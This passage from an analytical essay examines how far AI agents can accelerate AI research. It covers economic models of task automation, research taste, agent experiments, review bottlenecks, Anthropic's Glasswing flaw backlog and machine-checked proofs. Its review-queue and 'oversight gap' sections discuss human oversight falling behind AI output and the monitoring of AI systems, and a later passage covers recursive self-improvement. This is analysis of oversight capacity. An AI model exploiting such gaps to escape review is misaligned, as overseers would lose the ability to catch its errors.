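His main examples use θ = −1, which is equivalent to σ = 0.5. They start with machines doing half of all research tasks and receiving a third of research spending, in line with official figures in which labour accounts for about two thirds.

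Suppose first that machines become infinitely good at what they already do but take over nothing new. Progress per dollar rises by a factor of 2.25, the product of two factors of 1.5. The first comes from the budget. Machines now cost almost nothing, so the laboratory can spend all its money on researchers instead of two thirds of it, and it employs 1.5 times as many. The second comes from the unlimited machine work itself. A laboratory that could not find more researchers to hire would get only the second factor.

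If machines instead take over every human task but are no better at the new tasks, on average, than at their old ones, the gain with these starting figures happens to be 2.25 again. Jones gets very large gains only when machines become much better and also take over many more tasks. The right-hand column below shows his upper limits, which assume infinitely good machines. The middle column applies the ceiling from the previous table, also at σ = 0.5, to a laboratory where people did everything at the start.

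| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if people did everything at the start | Limit in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 100 | 225 |

His figures are always 2.25 times as high because he assumes that AI perfects the work machines were already doing, as well as taking over human tasks. His percentages also refer only to the tasks that people still do. People start with half of all tasks, so if AI takes over 90% of theirs, they are left with 5% of the total.

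Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. This would require AI to take over roughly half of the human tasks. If it took over much less, no number of machines, however intelligent, would be enough. If AI takes over 60% of human tasks, machines have to become about a hundred times as productive as they are now to reach that speed, and at 80% only about ten times. He concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

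Economic history gives this some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for any new task, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. However, they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated and when, and the result depends heavily on its answers. They estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but this lower bound drops to 0.1 if automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

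### Where the values of σ come from

All these results depend on σ, but nobody has measured it between the tasks of software research, and the values in use come from elsewhere.

Several models of AI-driven growth set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. According to Tadepalli, these models draw on estimates of how easily whole economies replace workers with machines and buildings. Tadepalli's own starting value of 0.61 comes from one of them, GATE, which Epoch AI built to study the automation of the economy. Economy-wide estimates may be of very little help in judging whether tests can replace hypotheses in research.

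Even for the economy as a whole, these values may be too high. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.3, and newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that all such figures are upper bounds on σ between tasks. When wages rise, companies shift towards products and methods that need less of the expensive tasks, and they also move some tasks from people to machines. Economy-wide data combine the two responses, but only the shift between tasks should count towards σ. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3. With 90% of the work automated, changing σ from 0.61 to 0.3 cuts the ceiling from about 370 to 27.

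They also have more direct evidence that σ is below 1. If computing were a good substitute for other things, businesses would have responded to its collapsing price by buying enough more to raise the share of their income they spent on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are now everywhere. This fits a σ below 1 for computing in the economy as a whole, but it does not show how far below 1 σ is, and it is not specific to research.

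For research itself, Benjamin Jones relies mainly on Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), a study that compared how often other researchers cite a team's work with how often they cite the work of its individual members. The team's result was typically close to the harmonic average of the members' individual results, so the less-cited members predicted it better than the most-cited members did. A harmonic average corresponds to σ = 0.5. But the study compared teams with different members, not teams that did different amounts of work on each task. A weak co-author can lower the quality of everything the team does, which is different from having too few hypotheses and too many tests.

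Jones also cites Amdahl's law as an example of θ = −1, or σ = 0.5, whereas the table above puts Amdahl's ceiling in the column for σ = 0. Both are correct because they describe different situations. Amdahl's formula is a harmonic average of the steps' speeds, which matches σ = 0.5 if each step's output is taken to be its speed and nobody changes jobs. In a laboratory that moves people to wherever they are most needed, each step's output is the amount of work finished, and Amdahl's fixed proportions mean σ = 0. Jones's laboratory does move its budget around, so Amdahl's law does not justify using σ = 0.5 in his model. A project with fixed proportions would have much lower limits in that model than σ = 0.5 implies.

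His most intuitive argument comes from his own field, economics. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He takes this as strong evidence for a low σ. However, the example counts against σ = 1 only if inverting matrices was a sizeable part of economic research to begin with. A lifetime is about 40 million minutes. If σ is 1, so that there is no ceiling, and the task has a weight of 1% in economic research, doing it 40 million times faster would raise total output by only 19%. With a weight of 10%, output would rise almost sixfold, which economists would presumably have noticed.

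*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) assumes a different value, σ = 1, in its formula for research effort. The paper models companies that use AI to combine ideas from distant fields. It examines the kind of research that companies choose and does not try to estimate the limits on research speed. Taken literally, though, the formula implies that enough AI could make up for any shortage of researchers.

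Jones's best-known result, that AI must take over about half of human tasks for a tenfold gain, depends heavily on the choice of σ. With the same starting figures, his formula puts the required share at 85% for σ = 0, 70% for σ = 0.3 and 39% for σ = 0.61.

An experiment could narrow down σ. Jones suggests using existing tests of AI systems. PaperBench, for example, tests whether an AI system can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. Researchers could vary the effort put into each kind of task and measure how the final result changes. The value of σ would be high if ten times as much coding and testing rescued projects that began with a poor hypothesis, and low if it made hardly any difference. Reproducing published papers is not ideal for this, though, because somebody else has already chosen the problem and the hypothesis.

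### Software as almost pure thought

Jones expects the limits to differ by field. Developing a drug or testing a theory in particle physics takes a lot of physical experimentation, and he thinks progress there might accelerate only modestly even with superintelligent machines. In pure mathematics and software design, he writes, nearly all the tasks consist of thinking, so a superintelligence could apparently speed up progress enormously.

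This claim is about α rather than σ. Software tasks may be just as complementary as those in other fields, since one fatal bug can make a thousand good lines of code useless. But if all the tasks consist of thinking, AI could take over the last of them without having to do laboratory work or wait for clinical trials, and the human-only share could become very small. At σ = 0.5, reducing that share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 100 to 10,000.

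AI research is less purely mental than ordinary programming because it also needs large experiments on expensive computers. People also still do much of the thinking themselves, such as deciding whether the timing of a learning rate deserves a thousand runs and whether to believe the results.

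## Choosing problems and forming hypotheses

*Research taste* is skill in judging which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Researchers need it to decide, for example, whether the timing of a learning rate deserves a thousand runs. Anthropic says that people for now have an advantage over AI in taste and judgement. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

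One part of taste, deciding whether to trust a result, is part of checking it. The rest consists of four judgements, and the learning-rate researcher had to make all of them.

| Judgement | In the learning-rate project |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Picking one oddity out of a dozen, because even a small saving on training is worth a lot |
| Proposing the idea | Guessing that a long plateau and a steep drop would save computing |
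| Picking the next experiment | Running one larger model after the gain vanished at the third size |
| Knowing when to stop | Writing the memo at a 3% gain instead of testing further or dropping the idea |

Research taste is hard to train into an AI system. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so developers can give a coding system feedback on millions of attempts. By contrast, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that the outcomes that show a research idea's value are sparse and come long after the idea. The learning-rate researcher spent 100 hours finding out whether a single idea was any good.

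AI therefore does much better when the goal is fixed, meaning someone has already chosen the problem and a way to score the answers. With an open goal, the researcher also has to decide what would count as progress.

### Work towards a fixed goal

With each model release, Anthropic asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples measure the speed of the finished program, so they are not task speed-ups. Calculating the task speed-up would require knowing how long a person takes to reach 52 times, which is hard to infer from the time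 needed to reach 4 times because the first fourfold gain is presumably the easiest.

Anthropic also gave agents a whole research problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. A method that uses only the weak model's supervision and brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, equivalent to a score of 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, equivalent to 79.4%.

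The two sides did not compete on equal terms, because the agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working full time put in about 80 hours a week. Still, the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the kind of problem the learning-rate researcher was guarding against with her last, larger run.

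AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, and then an agent found improvements overnight that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. Some of these improvements affected one another in ways that are easy for a person to overlook. Karpathy concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever an objective measure exists, but he does not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

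An agent needs little taste in choosing ideas when it has a reliable score and each trial takes little time and compute, because it can try the bad ideas too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, for a combined improvement of about 11%. A company could not choose its next big training run this way if each trial took a month on thousands of chips.

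### Inventing a new method

Some ideas are hard for agents to find even when the score they are trying to improve is fixed. Cunningham and Shetty cite several benchmarks from 2025 on which agents sped up programs in superficial ways but failed to discover new algorithms. On another benchmark from that year, one of the largest gains, a 142-fold speed-up, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library of fast matrix routines, so a large speed-up does not necessarily involve invention.

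The AI company Prime Intellect runs a test in which agents look for a better way to train a model, starting from a script that needs 3,290 steps. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps. The winning changes include schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, similar to the learning-rate researcher's idea. But the agents start with a considerable advantage because a better method is already known to exist, whereas the researcher had to decide whether there was one to find.

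OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers working on pretraining, the first stage of training, credited people with every central idea and AI with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

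These are recollections, and an idea worked out in conversation may have no clear author. If the recollections are roughly right, AI went from implementing pretraining ideas to helping shape them within about two months. Some of the researchers complained that agents lack taste and produce poor work that needs close review before anyone tries it at a larger scale. One had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in coming up with ideas for much longer.

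AI may be better at judging ideas than at coming up with them. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed. If this also holds for a company's unpublished ideas, AI could rank a long list of proposals even if people still write most of them.

### Picking the next experiment and knowing when to stop

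Once a project is under way, research is largely a series of decisions about what to try next. Anthropic reviewed records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026, on problems such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which also saw how the session ended, then judged whether the AI's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

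The test covers only moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so it does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Suppose a researcher makes a hundred decisions and ten lead to detours. Claude might improve on six of those ten and still do worse on most of the other ninety, and nobody knows in advance which ten will go wrong. With 129 moments, each percentage also has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The test is more useful for comparing models, which is how Anthropic uses it, and by that comparison Claude's choices have improved.

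Sensible next steps can lead nowhere if nobody notices that the whole approach is failing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

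The agents did practically all of the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

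The trouble started when the agents tested their first hypotheses. They used small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on a hypothesis too early, as soon as a test failed. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It argued instead that no such detector could exist, which one of the human authors called a huge leap from a few failed attempts. Despite dropping hypotheses so quickly, neither agent gave up on its project as a whole.

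An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons that the human authors gave later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and had their own answers to compare with the papers'. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the problems came up again, although the agent found more realistic data.

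If AI can recognize bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, as the reviews may suggest, developers could use AI reviewers to train research agents, avoiding the slow feedback that makes research taste hard to teach. But both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

Developers have released stronger models since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. That standard applies to the work as a whole, so the result does not show whether a lack of taste was the cause.

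### Choosing the problem

In the projects so far, people chose the problem. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) left more of that choice to AI. A person set the general area in a sentence or two, and an agent wrote candidate questions, chose one, did the research on a laptop and wrote a paper.

The sentence or two describing the area greatly affected which problems the agent chose. In an early run with no area specified, the agent generated two questions, picked a classical probability problem and finished within 12 minutes, although it had three hours. When the area was computer science, 7 of the 15 candidates in one run concerned storage, compression or similar limits, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage. After Fujimura replaced computer science with a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, 14 of 15 candidates were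 about societal problems. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole shift.

Fujimura then fixed the instructions and reported all of the next five runs, including the weak ones. The agents completed all five papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers from two other companies rated most of the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference. Their average scores for novelty were 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. No agent could see the earlier runs, yet four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data, and the last two used the same inventory of American wetlands. This is partly because the instructions asked for a recent technology with public data, and few technologies qualify.

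This repetition can limit the speed-up, because a laboratory that runs a thousand agents gains little if they all have the same idea. Tadepalli's model of research includes a discount for duplicated work, and Fujimura's runs suggest that the discount could be large when many similar agents choose their own problems. People could reduce the duplication by giving each agent a different area, but they would then be doing part of the choosing again.

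At the AI companies, people still do most of the work of choosing problems and forming hypotheses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that its coding agents produce. The amount of text is a poor measure of decision-making, though, because ending a project can take one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

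### The apple-picking model

If agents can improve on an expert's code overnight but have trouble inventing new methods, how much will they add to progress? Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, compare research to picking apples. Each apple is an improvement to an algorithm. Agents are like cheap robots that reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree but pick more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is

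λ × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

Here λ (lambda) is the share of apples within the agents' reach. The two *x* terms are the amounts spent on humans (h) and agents (a), and the two *r* terms measure how fast each finds unpicked apples for a given amount of money. Spending on agents appears only in the first half of the formula, so no amount of it will get the apples beyond their reach picked.

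Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1 per $10,000). The first $26,000 spent on agents brings in about 56% of all the apples. People would need $81,000 to pick as many. But spending another $26,000 on agents would bring in only another 4% of the apples, whereas spending it on people would bring in 10%. The best plan is to start with agents and switch to people after spending about $26,000, when an extra dollar brings in the same number of apples whether it is spent on agents or people.

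After the switch, people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without agents. AI has moved research forward once, but the pace afterwards is the same as before. In the apple-picking model, this happens because AI completes some projects on its own and contributes nothing to the rest. Amdahl's formula instead assumes that AI speeds up part of every project, so the gain lasts.

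A better model can find improvements that earlier models could not, which produces another jump in progress. If new models come out often enough, the jumps blend into fast and fairly steady progress. Agents could keep the process going by themselves. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Cunningham and Shetty, progress would become explosive if each doubling of the time horizon led to improvements that more than doubled the time horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the ability of current models.

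The model also implies that the common practice of measuring an agent by the amount of human working time it matches can mislead. If an agent does as well as a person given a week, running it twice will not match a person given two weeks, because the first run has already found the easy improvements. The model also implies that agents will look better in tests on code that only people have worked on than in tests on code that other agents have already improved. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates of what agents could add to well-optimized algorithms in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

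The model has limitations. A low apple is by definition one that an agent can pick, so the model cannot predict which discoveries agents can make. It also leaves out the help AI gives people, such as Codex's suggestions at OpenAI. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can also create new low apples. For example, once the learning-rate researcher has shown that the timing matters, an agent can tune the new schedule.

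### How much progress depends on direction

People who doubt that AI can drive its own progress often argue that the work left to humans matters most. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude now does very well. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also treats much of AI research as software engineering, but as an assumption on which the rest of its argument depends.

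The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, offers some evidence for Anthropic's account. Cunningham and Shetty report that contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 between May 2024 and early 2026, in 77 steps. One of the deepest ideas was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers, which cut the time by 21%. That is a large gain for one idea, but it would take about fifteen such gains to produce the whole improvement. Two of the other big steps, which saved 32% and 30%, came from importing known techniques.

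But two improvements from AI systems saved only about 1% each, and it would take more than twenty of those to equal Muon. Muon has also spread far beyond the contest, and several developers have used it to train very large models. The contest favours small improvements because its goal is fixed and its trials take minutes. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is of this kind and how much is open-ended.

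Anthropic's argument also depends on the doubtful assumption that incremental work needs little taste. The two agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed at everyday judgements, such as which data to use, how large an experiment to run and when to start again, in work that did not require an idea on the scale of the transformer. In each of the 129 detours, an Anthropic researcher had gone wrong during ordinary debugging or investigation.

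But even if setting direction is decisive, it may take so little time that research could go many times faster with people still doing it. Anthropic supposes that it is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were the only human step left, Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to about 11 times at a share of 9% and 100 times at a share of 1%. In the learning-rate project, choosing the problem and forming the hypothesis took 10 of the 100 hours, which would limit the speed-up to 10 times.

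To get near such a ceiling, however, people who now choose a direction once a month would have to choose one every few days, just as well, even as they worked down to the weaker ideas on their lists.

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* suggests how AI could help even if it never chose a problem itself. It can write code, monitor experiments and point out anomalies, which shortens the time between having an idea and learning whether it works. People can then correct a bad direction after days instead of weeks. Companies also get many more records of which ideas succeeded, which they would need to train AI in research taste.

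## Checking, interpreting and writing up results

After her code ran, the learning-rate researcher still had to check whether it had run correctly, decide what the results meant and tell her colleagues. These are separate steps. She found the miscounted training steps in her first version by checking, but she had to interpret the missing gain at the largest size. Her memo had to give the head of the training team enough information to make a decision without repeating the experiments.

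When a programmer needs a week to write a change, an hour of a colleague's time to review it adds little to the total. If AI writes the change in ten minutes, that hour is most of the total, and a team can easily produce more changes than it can review. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have taken four years. At ten changes a day, reviewing those fixes would take more than 80 working days.

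### A review queue

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive. Some changes still wait, because they arrive at irregular times and some take longer to review than others. The simplest standard model of a queue assumes that arrival times and review times both vary at random. The average time from submission to decision is then 1/(capacity − arrivals) days, which here is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day.

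If AI raises arrivals to 9.5 a day, an increase of 19%, the average time quadruples to two days, even though the reviewers can still handle everything that arrives. The delay grows because they have less spare capacity to catch up after a busy spell. When they had room for two extra changes a day, they could clear a burst of ten in five days, but with room for only half a change a day they need 20 days, and another burst has usually arrived by then.

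| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 40 | Three days longer with each day that passes | 30 more each day |

At 40 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit, even if changes arrive at regular intervals. After 20 working days, 600 changes are waiting, and a change submitted then will wait 60 days. The team now writes five times as many changes as before but releases only 10 a day instead of 8, a gain of 25%.

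### Ways to shorten the queue

The team could move people from writing to reviewing. But to get the average back to half a day with 40 arrivals a day, it would need capacity for 42 reviews a day, more than four times what it has. Most teams will look for an option that takes fewer people.

One option is *sampling*, in which reviewers read 10 of the 40 changes and the team releases the rest unread. Suppose one change in 50 has a serious fault and the reviewers catch every fault in what they read. If they pick changes at random, about 12 faults get through in 20 working days, compared with none when they read everything. Sampling lets the team estimate how common faults are, but it leaves the faults in the unread changes unfixed. It makes most sense when mistakes are easy to undo, or when the team can tell in advance which changes are risky.

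*Automated review* uses AI to read the changes. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before they can enter the company's code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs. The figure doesn't account for false alarms, which take up engineers' time. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

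An automated reviewer shortens the human queue only if it lets people read fewer changes or read them faster. In the example, it would have to approve or reject 32 of the 40 changes by itself to bring the human reviewers back to 8 a day. If a person still reads every change afterwards, the code gets safer but the queue stays about as long.

The team could also combine changes into packages of four. That would bring arrivals back down to 10 a day, but each package would contain four times as much to read. Reviewers who are as careful as before could handle only 2.5 packages a day, and to keep up with all 10 they would have to give each line a quarter of the attention. One bad change can also hold up the three good ones in its package.

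Finally, the team could review less because AI has become more reliable. On Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. But if a team releases five times as many changes, the share with faults has to fall to a fifth to keep the number of faults the same.

People who review less may also get worse at it. Chan and colleagues use the term *oversight gap* for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Faster output increases the need, while researchers who no longer work on the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge that helps them spot errors. Some Anthropic employees worry about losing their own ability to write and critique code. But AI could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave much more detailed records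 of their work than people do, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways human employees would not accept.

### Human attention at Anthropic

Anthropic has seen an increase much like the one in the example. Its engineers made 5.1 times as many code commits, or saved changes, in May 2026 as in December 2025, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarizes the employment study by Wilmers and colleagues. By August, agents directed by employees were working about six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organizations, the ratio was 19 to one.

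Non-technical employees would need an estimated half a working week to read all their agents' output, based on the average amount of text an agent produces per session. They presumably leave much of it unread, and some of it may not need reading. Where the output does need checking, reading it is not enough, because a person who reads that a test passed still has to confirm that it did.

A second figure from the study is easier to misread because reports differ on what it measures. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older, but is also spending* reports that Claude spends around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session *delays* to waiting for people, which could be a much smaller share of the total time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic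 and the changing nature of work*, writes that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits better with TechRadar's version.

Hochstein also points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In the review example, agents that could write 40 changes a day could sit idle three quarters of the time, and the team would still release 10 a day. Idle agents are therefore a sign that people are the scarcer resource, but the idle time itself may do the business little harm.

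Employees have responded by using AI to manage AI. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Better tools for this may let one person keep track of more agents. But the company may find it harder to train future reviewers, because many programmers learn to judge code by writing a lot of it early in their careers, and the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026.

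### 38,000 possible security flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws has produced an unusually detailed public record of a review queue. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, the company gives partners access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. It also searches open-source programs itself. Anyone can read their code, and the people in charge of them, called maintainers, are often few.

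When a Claude model finds a possible flaw, an outside security firm normally tries to reproduce it and writes a report if it is real. The maintainers then have to assess the report, write a fix and release it. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed the following totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
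| Flaws that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have fixed | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the findings, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Some confirmed flaws have not reached the maintainers because nobody has had time to report them. Reported flaws then wait for the maintainers, who have fixed about 12% of them.

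Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a lower number of fixes, 217. It comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which lists another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why both counts are right. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, and 217 of those also have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

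The lower count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a company that sells data on security flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. VulnCheck sees no way to read these numbers "as anything but damning". But the share of flaws fixed was already low in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them (14%), according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. In November the share was 12%, and Anthropic had reported almost ten times as many flaws. The comparison is rough because the November figures include less serious flaws, but it suggests that maintainers are fixing many more flaws while the backlog keeps growing.

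A finding can also lose its value while it waits. In September, VulnCheck warned that someone else might find and fix the same flaw first. By November, the number of findings marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to more than 1,600.

More reviewers at the security firms would not solve the maintainers' problem. A high- or critical-severity flaw took an average of two weeks to fix, and by May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In October, Anthropic offered to send unreviewed findings straight to maintainers who sign up, a service intended for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid.

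The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience with reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 of the 34 published reports described no security flaw, confirmed 6 as minor and had 9 still to assess. This is only one project, whereas the testers' 97 findings came from 48, but he still had to examine all 19 reports that described no flaw. Since late October, curl has required reports of low or medium severity to be made in public, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

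Good evidence can make a report much easier to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, says that an engineer can verify a flaw right away if the report includes a working attack. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. But preparing each finding takes time, which limits how many the service can report.

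### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, a computer can sometimes check the whole result. *Lean* is a programming language for writing detailed proofs, which a program can check to confirm that every step follows from the ones before it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. The day after the release, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

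OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October and had to withdraw three, all from the group without machine-checked proofs in Lean (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). When a proof is machine-checked, people spend almost no time checking whether the argument is correct. They still have to ask whether the proof establishes the right statement, how it works and whether the result matters.

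Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. Someone has to read the statement of the theorem and compare it with the original problem. This takes no longer for a proof of 17 million lines than for a short one, so it is one of the exceptions Liang allowed to the rule that human effort grows with the size of the task.

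For an algorithm, the right statement can be harder to identify. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. For a signal of *n* numbers, the standard method takes about *n* log *n* operations. In November, OpenAI proved that about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations are enough, and that no method can use fewer. Andreas Maier describes the result and its machine-checked proof in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). The theorem holds in a standard mathematical model that counts arithmetic operations. Running time on a real chip also depends on moving data in and out of memory and on constant factors that the formula leaves out. An engineer who wants faster audio software would still have to write the program and time it.

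Judging whether a result matters also takes knowledge of the field. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could solve them in substantially fewer than about *n*² and *n*³ steps. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible, since for a list of a million numbers the lower exponent by itself saves about 1% of the steps in 3SUM. But the result matters a great deal to theory, because researchers had relied on the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solutions, and must now reconsider those arguments.

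An internal Anthropic model produced that proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. This went beyond checking, since a simpler proof is easier for others to understand and build on. For the Riemann hypothesis, Understanding AI expects mathematicians to spend months studying the proof to learn how it works.

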